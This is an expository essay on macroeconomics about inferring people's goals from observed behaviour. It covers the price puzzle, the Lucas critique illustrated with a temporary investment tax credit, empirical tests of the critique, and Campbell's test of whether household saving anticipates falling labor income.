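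Most central banks raise interest rates to restrain inflation, yet higher rates tend to come before higher inflation. Sims reported this pattern, which economists call the price puzzle, for several countries in *Interpreting the macroeconomic time series facts* (1992). An observer who inferred causes from the order of events would conclude that high interest rates cause inflation. If a central bank kept raising rates, the observer might conclude that it wanted inflation.

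A small model shows how the pattern can arise when the bank wants the reverse. Measure everything in percentage points from its normal or desired level. Let s be the inflationary pressure that the bank can see today, i the interest rate it sets and e noise that nobody can foresee. Inflation in the next period is

π = s − i + e,

so raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by one point. The bank offsets part of the pressure by setting i = 0.6s. Leaving out the noise, the outcomes are these:

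| Pressure the bank sees | Interest rate | Inflation next period | Inflation had the bank done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | −3 | −2 | −5 |

An observer without the first and last columns sees the rate go up by 3 and inflation then go up by 2. Since s = i/0.6, the relation in the data is

π = i/0.6 − i + e = 0.67i + e.

The regression slope is +0.67, although the true effect is −1. More data would only make the observer surer of the wrong sign.

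Knowing that the bank looks ahead is also not enough to identify the strength of its policy from records of interest rates and inflation. If the true effect of the rate is −b and the bank sets i = ks, the slope is 1/k − b. A slope of 0.67 fits an effective bank with b = 1 and k = 0.6. It fits equally well a bank whose rate has no effect (b = 0) and that raises the rate by 1.5 points for every point of pressure (k = 1.5). If the observer cannot measure s, the two banks can produce identical records.

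Suppose the observer learns from elsewhere that b is 1. The observer can then calculate k from the slope and use it to infer something about the bank's goals. A bank that minimises π² + wi², where w is its dislike of unusual interest rates relative to its dislike of inflation, will choose i = s/(1 + w), so k = 1/(1 + w). If k is 0.6, w must be two thirds. The bank wants stable inflation but will tolerate some instability to avoid moving its rate too far. The positive slope that seemed to show that the bank wants inflation can therefore measure its reluctance to fight inflation harder.

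### The thermostat

If the bank cares only about inflation, w is zero and the bank sets i = s. Inflation is then e, which is pure noise, and its correlation with the interest rate is zero. An observer might conclude that the rate has no effect and that the bank is either powerless or indifferent to inflation, even though the bank is doing everything it can to control it.

In a 2003 newspaper article, *The Fed's Thermostat*, Milton Friedman compared this situation to a house with a good thermostat. The furnace burns more fuel on cold days, so the rooms stay at the same temperature. Someone who compared fuel use with indoor temperature would find no relation and could conclude that the furnace was a waste of money. Willem Buiter had shown more generally, in *Granger-Causality and Policy Effectiveness* (1984), that a policy instrument can be effective without Granger-causing the outcome.

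The correlation between the interest rate and inflation is still zero when the bank forecasts imperfectly. Suppose the bank sees only a noisy signal x of the pressure s, and its best guess of s is 0.6x. If it cares only about inflation, it sets i = 0.6x, which leaves inflation of s − 0.6x + e. This is the bank's forecast error plus noise, and errors in a best forecast are uncorrelated with anything the forecaster knew, including the signal that determined the rate. Inflation does vary more than it would with perfect foresight. A bank that responds weakly because it forecasts poorly therefore produces different data from one that forecasts well but dislikes moving its rate.

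The goal is hidden only when we compare interest rates with inflation. An observer who could measure inflationary pressure would find that the interest rate follows it closely, just as the fuel bill follows the weather. A change of policy regime would also help reveal the goal. Friedman noted that American inflation became much steadier after the mid-1980s, as room temperature would if someone installed a thermostat. Perfect offsetting is also an extreme assumption, because real policymakers probably cannot cancel every shock. Sims makes this objection to a 1943 model by the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, in which the government can do so and hit any level of national income.

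### Removing what the bank foresaw

Imperfect control can help researchers estimate how the interest rate affects inflation. Suppose the bank sets i = 0.6s + m, where m is unrelated to inflationary pressure and might reflect a new chairman's temperament or a committee's compromise. Let s have a variance of 1 and m a variance of 0.04. A regression of inflation on the interest rate still gives a badly wrong slope of +0.5. But a researcher who knows s can subtract the part of i that s explains, leaving m. Inflation is 0.4s − m + e, so its slope on m is −1, the true effect.

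Christina Romer and David Romer applied this idea in *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks* (2004). Federal Reserve staff prepare forecasts before each policy meeting, and the central bank later releases them. Romer and Romer worked out how far policymakers intended to move the interest rate at meetings from 1969 to 1996. They regressed these intended changes on the staff's forecasts of inflation, output growth and unemployment, and kept the part the forecasts did not explain. After an unexplained rise of one percentage point, industrial production fell by up to 4.3%, reaching its lowest point after about two years. Prices hardly moved for nearly two years and then fell steadily. After four years, they were almost 6% lower than they would otherwise have been. Once the rate changes explained by the forecasts were removed, higher rates no longer seemed to raise prices.

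The method works only if the forecasts contain nearly everything the policymakers knew. Suppose that, in the model, the staff's figures miss a tenth of the variance of s, but the policymakers respond to all of s. The researcher's residual then combines m with the bank's response to the part of s that the figures missed, and the estimated effect shrinks from −1 to about −0.21. The bias is this large because m is small. Boragan Aruoba and Thomas Drechsel (2024), in *Identifying Monetary Policy Shocks*, tried to close such gaps by using the wording of the staff's documents as well as the numbers.

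Other economists questioned the size of the effects. Olivier Coibion (2012), in *Are the Effects of Monetary Policy Shocks Big or Small?*, found that the large estimated fall in output depended heavily on data from 1979 to 1982, when the Federal Reserve was targeting bank reserves, and on the number of lags in the regression. He judged that the true effects were probably medium-sized. Valerie Ramey (2016), in *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation*, found that results for more recent decades were much less stable. She suggested that true shocks had become rare because policy was now so systematic. This is the thermostat problem again, since researchers have less of m to study when a central bank does its job better.

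Sims had tried earlier, in 1986, to separate the bank's actions from its responses without using its forecasts. He assumed that the Federal Reserve could not respond to output or prices within the same quarter, because the data arrive late, and that interest rates affect investment only after a delay. Under these assumptions, a tightening reduced output and slowly lowered prices, and unpredictable policy changes explained only a modest share of the variation in output. Sims acknowledged that he chose his assumptions partly because they gave reasonable responses. This weakens the fall in prices as evidence, since a version with the price puzzle would have seemed unreasonable to him.

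### Acting on a reversed reading

An outside observer who gets the sign wrong misjudges the bank, but someone who runs the bank on the same belief can do more harm and may also learn more. Suppose a new governor takes the slope of +0.67 to mean that higher rates raise inflation, and so fights inflation by cutting the rate, setting i = −0.6s. When the pressure is 5, inflation comes to 8 instead of 2. The slope in the new data is −2.67, so the governor's own decisions soon produce evidence against the belief behind them, whereas the prayers in Murcia produced no such evidence.

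In other settings, acting on a reversed belief does no harm and brings no correction. Spiegler (2021), in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, examines firms that forecast inflation after seeing how fast money is growing. Let θ be money growth, x inflation and a the firms' forecast. Employment, y, depends on inflation and on what firms expected:

x = θ + ε and y = x − λa + η,

where ε and η are independent noise. Firms want their forecast to be as close as possible to inflation, so they should choose a = θ. But they have the causes backwards. They believe that employment drives inflation and that employment has nothing to do with money growth or their own forecasts. Spiegler shows that they will choose

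a = θ / (1 + τ(1 − λ)),

where τ is the variance of ε divided by the variance of η.

Suppose τ is 1 and money growth is 4. If λ is 0, the forecast has no effect on employment, and the firms are what Spiegler calls spectators. They forecast inflation of 2, but the correct forecast is 4. They know from experience that the best guess of inflation is half of money growth plus half of employment. Employment averages 4 when money growth is 4, so the guess should be 2 + 2. But the firms think employment is unrelated to money growth, so they use its overall average, which is zero. This mistake has less effect when inflation follows money growth closely. If τ were 0.1, they would forecast about 3.6.

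If λ is 1, expected inflation has no effect on employment, because the forecast fully offsets it. The firms then forecast 4, as they would if they understood the economy. Employment equals x − a + η, the firms' forecast error plus noise. That error carries no information about money growth, so treating employment as an independent cause does not distort their forecast. An economist who studied the same figures and confused cause and effect in the same way could still give the government bad advice about employment.

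This protection depends on the offset being complete, and Spiegler's results assume linear relations and normally distributed noise. In a variation where y does cause x and the decision maker overlooks only their own influence on y, a stronger influence makes the mistake worse.

Where the protection holds, accurate forecasts do not show that firms know what causes inflation. An observer could test whether they do by watching their forecasts when the government raises employment by hiring people for reasons unrelated to money or prices. In Spiegler's model, this hiring would leave inflation unchanged, so firms that had the causes right would keep their forecast at 4, while firms that had them backwards would raise it.

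## Firms that time investment around a tax credit

When the new governor reversed the bank's rule for setting interest rates, the old relation between rates and inflation disappeared, although the economy worked as it had before. Something similar can happen when a government changes a policy and the public adjusts. Business investment is a good example because a machine lasts for years and the best time to buy one depends on what the government will do next.

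### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, economists compared policies by simulating them in large econometric models, which are systems of equations fitted to past data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such simulations could not show what a new policy would do. This argument is called the Lucas critique. The equations for consumption, investment and wages reflect people's decision rules, which include forecasts because the best choice today depends on future prices, incomes and taxes. Those forecasts depend on policy, so a new policy changes the decision rules, and equations estimated under the old policy stop being accurate.

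In symbols, the models had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is chance and θ is a list of numbers estimated from past data. Users of the models tried out different paths for x and assumed that θ would stay the same. Lucas pointed out that policy usually follows some rule of its own. If λ describes that rule, then θ depends on λ, and he wrote it as θ(λ). Past data from a single policy rule give only one value of this function. To predict the effects of a new rule, an economist has to know how θ changes with λ.

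Lucas hoped that tastes and technology, the structural parameters that economists often call "deep", would stay fixed when policy changed. The numbers in θ mix these parameters with people's beliefs about policy, so anyone who reads θ as a description of what people want will misjudge their wants whenever those beliefs change.

Lucas credited the idea to Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) also traces it to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who raised the same problem in the 1930s when he criticised the first econometric models.

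### A credit that may not last

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated in 1967 how such measures affected American investment, and Lucas considered their work the best of its kind. But they assumed that firms regarded every tax change as permanent. Lucas objected that a credit meant to fight recessions works because it is temporary, which gives firms a reason to buy now instead of later.

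Suppose a machine costs 100, interest is 14% a year, and 15% of the machine wears out each year. A firm that buys one has given up 114 by the end of the year, counting interest, and still owns 85% of a machine. If new machines still cost 100, what is left is worth 85, so holding the machine for the year has cost the firm 29.

Now the government offers a 10% credit. The firm pays 90, or 102.6 with interest. If the credit is permanent, new machines will also cost 90 next year, so the remainder will be worth only 76.5. Holding the machine then costs 26.1, which is 2.9 less than without the credit. If the credit will end after a year, new machines will go back to 100 and the remainder will be worth 85. Holding the machine then costs 17.6, a saving of 11.4. The firm gains more from the temporary credit because next year's machines will not be discounted, so the machine it owns keeps more of its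 value.

Lucas lets the credit switch on and off at random. If it is off this year, it comes on next year with probability q. If it is on, it stays on with probability p. Firms know both probabilities. When the credit comes on, the amount of capital that firms want rises by

BΨ[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)],

where Ψ is the size of the credit, r the interest rate and δ the rate of depreciation. B depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, how much a machine produces and how heavily the government taxes profits. For the machine above, the holding costs are these:

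| What firms expect | Cost in a year without the credit | Cost in a year with the credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, but permanent once it comes (q = 0, p = 1) | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one (q = 0.2, p = 0) | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| On and off in alternate years (q = 1, p = 0) | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

A credit that comes and goes every other year has about 7 times the effect of one that firms expect to keep. A credit that is off for five years on average and on for one has about 4.5 times the effect.

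Part of the difference comes from what firms do before the credit arrives. In the alternating case, a firm without the credit knows that new machines will be cheaper next year and that its own will lose value as a result. Holding a machine costs it 37.5 instead of 29, so it postpones purchases. Investment falls because firms expect the credit, then recovers when the credit arrives. An observer who saw this sequence would naturally but wrongly conclude that firms had lost interest in expanding and that the credit revived it.

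The formula therefore compares years with and without the credit under a policy that firms already understand. It does not measure the effect of introducing such a policy for the first time. When the policy is new, firms have not been delaying investment to wait for the credit, and a one-year credit has about 3.9 times the effect of a permanent one.

Lucas offered these numbers as orders of magnitude. He assumed that firms reach their desired capital within a year, and thought that slower adjustment would probably lower the ratio of 4.5 somewhat. He also held the price of new machines constant, though a rush of orders might raise it. In practice, a government would be more likely to offer the credit when it expected weak demand, so q and p would change with the business cycle.

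### A belief that looks like a preference

In every row of the table, the firm has the same aim of maximising the present value of what it expects to receive after tax. Only its beliefs about next year's credit differ. Suppose an observer sees how much capital firms add when the five-years-off, one-year-on credit arrives, but assumes, as Hall and Jorgenson did, that firms expect the credit to last. The observer will attribute the response to a saving of 2.9 when the true difference in cost was 13.1. The estimate of B will be 4.5 times too high, so the observer will greatly overestimate how eager firms are to invest.

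A high B with a lasting credit can produce the same response as a low B with a brief one, so more data would not help, as with the two central banks that left identical records. The observer needs to know what firms expected. If the credit has come and gone for decades under a stable rule, and firms have rational expectations, the observer can count how often it switched and use those frequencies for q and p. The American credit introduced in 1962 had no such history. Lucas thought it would be difficult and perhaps impossible to work out how long firms had expected it to last.

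An observer can also compare two credits of the same size, one that the government has announced as permanent and one with a fixed end date that firms believe. If the same value of B explains both responses, the observer has good reason to think that firms had the same aim each time. Lucas similarly concluded that, in general, outsiders can predict people's responses only when both sides share a view of what those people must forecast, so policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must "take the latter into their confidence".

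A temporary measure can also have a smaller effect than a permanent one. A household that receives a one-off tax rebate is hardly richer over its lifetime, so it has little reason to spend much more. In *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, Taylor (2013) studied the rebates the American government paid in 2008. An extra dollar of ordinary after-tax income was associated with about 21 cents of extra consumption in the same month, whereas an extra dollar of rebate was associated with about 5 cents, which he could not distinguish from zero. This is one episode, during a recession, but the difference is in the direction Lucas's argument predicts.

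### Good forecasts and useless simulations

Lucas praised the econometric models' short-term forecasting record but said that it had no bearing on whether they could evaluate policies. Forecasters often ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations, and adjusted the constants whenever recent errors ran in one direction. These habits make sense if θ drifts slowly, and they keep next quarter's forecast accurate, but they don't help predict the effects of a policy that would change θ substantially.

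An equation can predict how firms will respond to a tax credit under the existing policy but fail when the policy changes. Suppose an economist fits an equation to a century of data in which the credit is, on average, off for five years and then on for one. The equation correctly predicts what firms will do the next time the credit comes on. The government then asks what would happen if the credit became permanent, so the economist simulates an endless run of years with the credit on. This treats the cost of holding a machine as if it would fall permanently from 30.7 to 17.6. But once firms know that the credit is permanent, the cost will fall only to 26.1. The simulation therefore overstates the increase in desired capital almost three times, even though the equation fits the past data perfectly.

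The most important example in the 1970s was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. Many models implied that a government could permanently raise output by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's example, sellers in separate markets see their own price but not the general price level. When a seller's price rises, the seller cannot tell whether customers want more of the product or all prices are rising, so it assumes some of both. Output therefore rises above normal only when inflation is higher than sellers expected.

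Suppose output rises by half a percent for each point of unexpected inflation, and sellers have come to expect 2%. An economist who compares output with inflation will find

output above normal = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

When sellers learn to expect inflation of 6%, the constant in this equation changes from −1 to −3, and output returns to normal instead of staying 2% above it. The slope can change too. If inflation becomes more erratic, sellers will attribute more of any price rise to general inflation and respond less. An observer might conclude from the original equation that sellers like inflation, although they only want to produce more when their own product is relatively expensive.

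The economist David Glasner, in Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, objects that this example proves less than it seems to, because it has only one good and the only possible error is that sellers misjudge the general price level. He suggests that average output might depend on inflation if higher output in one market raised demand in others, though he did not work out such a model. His objection applies to the claim that inflation cannot raise output permanently, but it does not justify inferring a permanent trade-off from the old equation.

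### The Keynesian replies

Lucas had shown that a change of policy could make an equation fail, but he had not measured how often this happened or how much it mattered. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) describes how Keynesian economists, whose models were his main target, took up this question. Most accepted his logic. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud said that Lucas's examples showed only a possibility, and that Lucas and his allies should have tested it.

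Some younger Keynesians ran the tests themselves. Alan Blinder modeled American inflation using past inflation and unemployment, and checked whether the weights on past inflation changed between 1955 and 1987. They should have shifted if people had begun to forecast inflation differently during the 1970s, but he found no significant change. Robert Gordon and Stephen King found that the Federal Reserve's rule for money growth changed in 1967, but the equation for inflation did not.

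Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979 and tightened policy sharply to bring inflation down, which provided a harder test. Olivier Blanchard re-estimated forecasters' 1978 Phillips curve, adding the later years one at a time. The coefficients hardly moved, at least until 1982. But when he did the same with an equation linking long-term to short-term interest rates, he found that expectations had changed and that the Lucas critique applied.

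These results do not show that workers and employers ignored the new policy. Blanchard gave two possible explanations for the stable wage equation. People may have gone on forecasting inflation in the old way, or their forecasts may never have mattered much to wages. The economist Bennett McCallum added that people had little reason to change their forecasts if they doubted that the Federal Reserve would persist. That is a fair defence of the critique, but it makes the critique harder to test. An economist then has to know both what the policy was and what people believed about it, and McCallum did not propose a way to find out what they believed.

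The Keynesians had another explanation for why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, which their models had failed to predict. Otto Eckstein simulated six kinds of disturbance in a large commercial model, including looser monetary policy, higher food prices and a devaluation of the dollar. Only a rise in energy prices produced both high inflation and high unemployment. However, this result comes from the type of model that Lucas was criticising.

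In letters that Goutsmedt and colleagues quote, Lucas told Stanley Fischer, then at MIT, that there was "a mountain of evidence" for his view, and Fischer answered that it consisted of "examples, not empirical demonstrations". Lucas then separated the question of whether unstable parameters seriously weaken the models as guides to policy from the question of whether they caused the bad forecasts of the 1970s. The Keynesians had a stronger case on the second. Even if oil prices explained all the forecast errors of that decade, it would still be a mistake to use the old equations to predict the effects of a permanent tax credit.

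### Why a stable equation proves little

Later researchers used more formal tests, usually estimating an equation separately before and after a known policy change and checking whether the coefficients differed by more than chance would explain. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) combined the results of many such studies. Support for the critique disappeared when the review excluded models with questionable specifications.

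But these tests often miss real changes. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, built artificial economies in which expectations of policy affected what people did. He simulated thirty years of quarterly data for each economy under one policy rule and thirty under another, using rules that economists had estimated for the United States before and after about 1980. People recognised the new rule at once. He then fitted a conventional model that left expectations out, and tested whether its coefficients had changed. The coefficients had changed by construction, but the typical test detected a change in only about 6% of samples, compared with the 5% in which such a test gives a false alarm when nothing has changed. The highest detection rate for any combination of economy and rules was 15.8%.

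Rudebusch attributes the result to small changes in the coefficients, not to a fault in the test. He thinks the coefficients moved very little because output responds weakly to interest rates in these economies. When he roughly doubled that response, the test detected changes more often, though never in more than half the samples. He concludes that economists can use conventional models for policy changes of the size seen in the past, but not necessarily for larger ones.

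An equation can look stable through a long series of small policy changes and still fail at the first large one. If the government shortened the average wait for a one-year credit from five years to four, q would rise from 0.2 to 0.25 and the response of desired capital would increase by about 3%. No test would detect so small a change in a few decades of noisy data. If the government made the credit permanent, the response would shrink to less than a quarter of its former size.

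Others do blame the tests. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique was important and found that a standard test could not detect this in small samples. Rudebusch replies that Lindé's model economy does not behave much like a real one. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, point out that a new policy can change the size of an equation's random errors as well as its coefficients. Common tests assume that the errors stay the same size, so they are likely to miss a change in the coefficients. When Lubik and Surico allowed the size of the errors to change, they found evidence for the critique both in simulated data and in American data around the policy change of the early 1980s.

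The two simulations also start from different assumptions about the 1970s. Lubik and Surico assume that the Federal Reserve responded so weakly to inflation that people's beliefs alone could have moved prices. Rudebusch strengthened the estimated responses in two of his three early rules to exclude this possibility. His policy changes may therefore have had milder effects, which could explain some of the disagreement.

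### Deep parameters that move

Lucas's followers tried to solve the problem by building models from tastes, technology and rational expectations, and estimating those deep parameters directly. If they had succeeded, their estimates should have stayed the same when policy changed.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested this with American data from 1966 to 1997. They compared a model that explains inflation and output by their own past with two models in which people look ahead. For known changes at the Federal Reserve, such as Volcker's arrival, they found no significant instability in the backward-looking model but rejected stability for both forward-looking models. The result has two weaknesses. When they let the data choose the date of the break, the backward-looking model also showed some instability. The simpler forward-looking model failed only because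 the average levels of inflation and output had shifted, and it fitted everything else too poorly for the test to be informative.

The same problem appears in research on investment. In *The Lucas critique revisited*, Stephen Oliner, Glenn Rudebusch and Daniel Sichel (1996) examined equations that describe how a forward-looking firm should spread its investment over time, and rejected the hypothesis that the supposedly deep parameters were stable. Hurtado, in *DSGE models and the Lucas critique*, notes that the parameters of more recent models, which derive the whole economy from the choices of forward-looking households and firms, also shift after policy changes when the models omit or misdescribe something important.

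Estrella and Fuhrer say this can happen when the economist is wrong about what people want or what limits their choices, or about how they form expectations. In either case, the error ends up in the estimated parameters and changes when policy does. Glasner goes further in Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015). New Classical models assume that everyone's plans fit together and that people can carry them out. He argues that when this assumption fails, as in a deep recession, the estimates no longer correspond to the parameters in the theory.

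An observer trying to infer goals should therefore be careful with any estimate that a model labels a preference. If the estimate changes whenever policy does, it probably still partly reflects people's beliefs. It is more likely to describe what they want if it stays the same through a large policy change that they understood.

### Actions and changes of regime

Christopher Sims accepted Lucas's logic but thought it rarely applied to the decisions governments actually make. In *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (1982), he argued that most policy actions carry out a fixed or slowly changing rule. Nobody can fully predict the political process that produces policy, so the public regards each decision as one more of its familiar outcomes. He called Lucas's critique "a cautionary footnote" to the usual methods. He later recalled in *Monetary Policy Models* that many economists had drawn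 a much stronger conclusion and treated the month-to-month choice of monetary policy as trivial or irrelevant.

In the tax-credit example, switching the credit on is an action, and changing q or p is a change of regime. The old equation predicts the effects of the action correctly because firms already took its probability into account. Lucas and Sims could agree on this arithmetic, but they disagreed about which kind of change governments usually make.

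Sims also argued that a forecaster need not separate expectations from everything else. To predict how a tax on peanuts will change their price, it is enough to know how the price has responded to such taxes before, without estimating supply and demand separately. This is a good defence of forecasting, but it does not help an observer who wants to know people's aims. The observer can use the equation for the tax credit to predict the next burst of investment and still not know whether firms are eager to expand or merely expect the credit to end.

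An action can be hard to distinguish from a change of regime, because the public has to infer the regime from the actions it sees. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) models an economy in which money growth follows one of two regimes, and people estimate which one they are in from the growth they observe. Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if its effects are well within the range that people are used to, so that it gives them no reason to revise their view of the regime. They found that many of the options the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest. They also found that a small intervention that persists is more likely to make a conventional model's forecasts inaccurate than a large one that soon ends.

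How much firms invest in response to a tax credit depends partly on how long they expect it to last. Suppose the government introduces a 10% credit. Firms think there is a 90% chance that it is a brief measure, with a 0.2 probability of renewal each year, and a 10% chance that it is a lasting one, with a 0.9 probability of renewal. They therefore put the chance of the first renewal at 27%, and the credit saves them 9.1 on each machine they hold for the year, compared with having no credit. The government then renews it three times. Each renewal is 4.5 times as likely under the lasting policy, so firms now think there is a 91% chance that the policy is lasting and an 84% chance of another renewal. The saving falls to 4.3. Firms want less capital than in the first year because they have less reason to hurry to buy before the credit ends, although the credit is as generous as before and their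 aim has not changed.

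## Households that save before their income falls

To infer a firm's aim from its response to a tax credit, an observer has to find out separately how long the firm expected the credit to last. Households' expectations are easier to study, because the amount a household saves can show what it expects. Someone who learns in spring that her hours will be cut in autumn may start saving at once. An observer who knew only the dates and amounts would see her saving rise and then her income fall, and might conclude that thrift had made her poorer, or that she saved because she wanted to work less.

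### Saving for a rainy day

According to the permanent income hypothesis, which Milton Friedman put forward in 1957, people base their spending on what they expect to earn over the long run. Campbell (1987), in *Does Saving Anticipate Declining Labor Income?*, drew a prediction about saving from it. Let y(t) be a household's labor income in year t, k(t) the interest on its wealth and r the interest rate. To keep its consumption steady, the household spends the interest plus the amount it could draw forever from the present value of its expected earnings:

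c(t) = k(t) + [r/(1+r)] × {y(t) + E[y(t+1)]/(1+r) + E[y(t+2)]/(1+r)² + …}.

The weights on present and future earnings add up to 1. Consumption therefore differs from current income only if the household expects its earnings to change. Subtracting consumption from total income and collecting the expected changes year by year gives its saving:

s(t) = −{E[Δy(t+1)]/(1+r) + E[Δy(t+2)]/(1+r)² + …},

where Δy is the change in labor income from the year before. Saving equals the present value of the declines in labor income that the household expects.

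Take a household that earns 1,000 a year and has no wealth. In year 0 it learns that it will earn only 900 from next year on. At 5% interest it saves 100/1.05, or about 95, straight away:

| Year | Labor income | Interest | Consumption | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 904.76 | 95.24 |
| 1 | 900 | 4.76 | 904.76 | 0 |
| 2 | 900 | 4.76 | 904.76 | 0 |

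The household cuts its spending when it hears the news, so it does not need to cut again when its pay falls. If it expected to lose 100 for only one year, it would save just 4.54, because the later recovery would cancel most of the loss. The amount saved therefore depends on both the size of the fall and how long the household expects it to last.

Income exceeds consumption in year 0, and the two are equal again in year 1 because income falls while consumption stays the same. Households are therefore not slowly adjusting their consumption to their income, although some econometricians had interpreted such gaps that way, much as Marsh and Merton did with company managers.

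### What the household knows

If households behave this way, saving will usually Granger-cause changes in labor income. Campbell (1986), the working-paper version, proves this by contradiction. If saving added nothing to a forecast based on past income, the best forecast of future declines would depend on past income alone. Saving equals that forecast, so it would have to be an exact function of past income. Whenever it is not, it must help to predict income. Campbell and Shiller's result for share prices and dividends follows the same logic.

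A worker who knows that her factory is about to close has information that is not in her past wages. An observer who sees her save 95 and is sure that she is smoothing her consumption can work out that she expects to lose the equivalent of 100 a year permanently. But the observer has to assume her goal to infer this belief, because someone saving for a car could put aside the same 95.

Across a whole country, saving might also cause incomes to fall. Keynes argued that when everyone tries to save more, shops sell less and employers cut wages or jobs. Saving would then precede the fall in income even if nobody had foreseen it. To distinguish this explanation from anticipation, an observer has to look at how much people save as well as when.

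### How the data can reject a supposed goal

A household that forecasts well must save in a way that fits how its income actually behaves. Suppose that changes in labor income follow

Δy(t) = aΔy(t−1) + e(t),

where nobody can foresee e, and that the household knows only its own past income. The formula for saving becomes

s(t) = −[a/(1 + r − a)] × Δy(t).

The number a appears both in the equation for income and in the household's decision rule. If a is −0.5, half of any rise disappears the next year, and the household should save about 32% of each rise. Suppose an observer estimated a at −0.5 from the income records but found that the household saved only 10% of each rise. The observer could then reject the claim that the household both forecasts rationally and smooths its consumption.

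Economists call such links cross-equation restrictions. Hansen and Sargent (1979) derived a convenient formula for these restrictions in *Formulating and Estimating Dynamic Linear Rational Expectations Models*, and came to regard them as the hallmark of models with rational expectations. Sargent (1978) applied the idea to employers in *Estimation of Dynamic Labor Demand Schedules Under Rational Expectations*. In that model, rational expectations and assumptions about technology limit how employment, overtime and real wages can move together.

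An earlier test shows what can go wrong without these restrictions. In 1967 Robert Solow and James Tobin tested whether expected inflation affects unemployment. They assumed that people forecast inflation from its past values, using weights that add up to 1. Sargent, in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, pointed out that the right weights depend on how inflation behaves. If only 30% of this year's inflation carries over into next year, people who understand this will use a weight of 0.3. An economist who insists on a weight of 1 will conclude that expected inflation has 70% of the effect of unexpected inflation, even if expected inflation has no effect.

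In Campbell's case the household may know more than its past income, so the observer needs two equations:

Δy(t) = a·Δy(t−1) + b·s(t−1) + noise

s(t) = c·Δy(t−1) + d·s(t−1) + noise.

The formula for saving implies that the household's expected saving this period equals last period's saving with interest, plus the expected change in labor income. In the table, for instance, 95.24 × 1.05 − 100 = 0. The formula therefore requires that c = a and d = b + 1 + r. Real data may violate these equalities, and a violation would be evidence against the supposed goal.

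### American saving from 1953 to 1984

Campbell tested them on quarterly American data for income and consumption per person from 1953 to 1984. Saving did Granger-cause changes in labor income, and higher saving came before lower income, as the smoothing motive predicts. With total consumption, one lag of each variable and an interest rate of about 1% a quarter, the estimates were these:

| Coefficient on | In the income equation | In the saving equation, if the theory holds | In the saving equation, as estimated |
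|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter's change in labor income | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.118 |
| Last quarter's saving | −0.140 | 0.870 | 0.835 |

The second row fits well, but the first does not. Leaving aside the average level of saving, Campbell found that deviations this large would arise by chance only about 0.1% of the time if the theory were true. The figure was 1.2% when he measured consumption by nondurable goods and services alone.

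He also asked how badly the theory failed, since a test can reject a theory that is nearly right. He used the two equations to forecast the present value of future declines in labor income and compared this forecast with actual saving. Their correlation was 0.96 for total consumption and 0.995 for nondurables and services. These figures are less impressive than they look because the forecast is itself built mostly from saving. According to the estimates in the table, it equals 1.22 times saving minus 0.52 times the latest change in income. Campbell acknowledged that the close fit probably owed something to the small amount of information in the equations.

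One lag and five lags were almost equally good by Campbell's criterion for choosing between models, but with five the correlation fell to 0.449 for nondurables and services and to −0.480 for total consumption. The forecast then seemed to move a few quarters before saving did. When Campbell allowed for temporary, unpredictable changes in consumption, the one-lag version of the theory survived the test, but the five-lag version still failed. Campbell and Clarida used the same method in *Household Saving and Permanent Income in Canada and the United Kingdom* and could reject the theory in both countries. Even the basic American finding may be fragile, because saving showed little ability to predict labor income in a longer sample with the adjustment for inflation that the theory calls for.

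The average level of saving fits the theory worst. Labor income grew by about $14 per person each quarter, after inflation. Households that expected this growth to continue should have borrowed against it, spending about $1,400 per person more than their income. Instead, Campbell's measure of saving averaged about $40, even though he had scaled consumption up by 6% to bring it in line with income.

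### Precaution, habit and borrowing limits

A rejection in a test of rationality does not show which assumption is wrong. The same was true when the deep parameters shifted with policy. So *Rationality, specification tests, and macroeconomic models* recommends treating such tests as checks on the whole model.

Precaution is the most obvious rival motive. A household whose yearly income is equally likely to rise or fall by 100 permanently expects no change on average. Under Campbell's formula it would save nothing, but a cautious household would save in case of the loss. Across many such households, saving would not be followed by a fall in average income. Wang, in *Caballero Meets Bewley*, explains that economists usually rule out precaution by giving people a quadratic utility function, under which risk does not affect how much they save. They also assume that people's impatience exactly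 matches the interest rate. Wang considers both assumptions implausible. Precaution would help explain why American households did not borrow against the growth of their income.

Habit would make households slow to change their spending. After news of a pay cut of 100, a household used to spending 1,000 might spend 960 in the first year and save only 40. It would have to cut further later, so an observer could predict its consumption from old news. The American figures show something like this. By the estimates above, a $100 rise in labor income in one quarter was followed by a further rise in consumption of about $32 in the next, on Campbell's scaled measure. Households that smooth their consumption would have adjusted as soon as they knew about the extra income. Campbell and Deaton allowed for consumers possibly knowing more than economists do, and still found that consumption usually changed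 by less than the news about income warranted.

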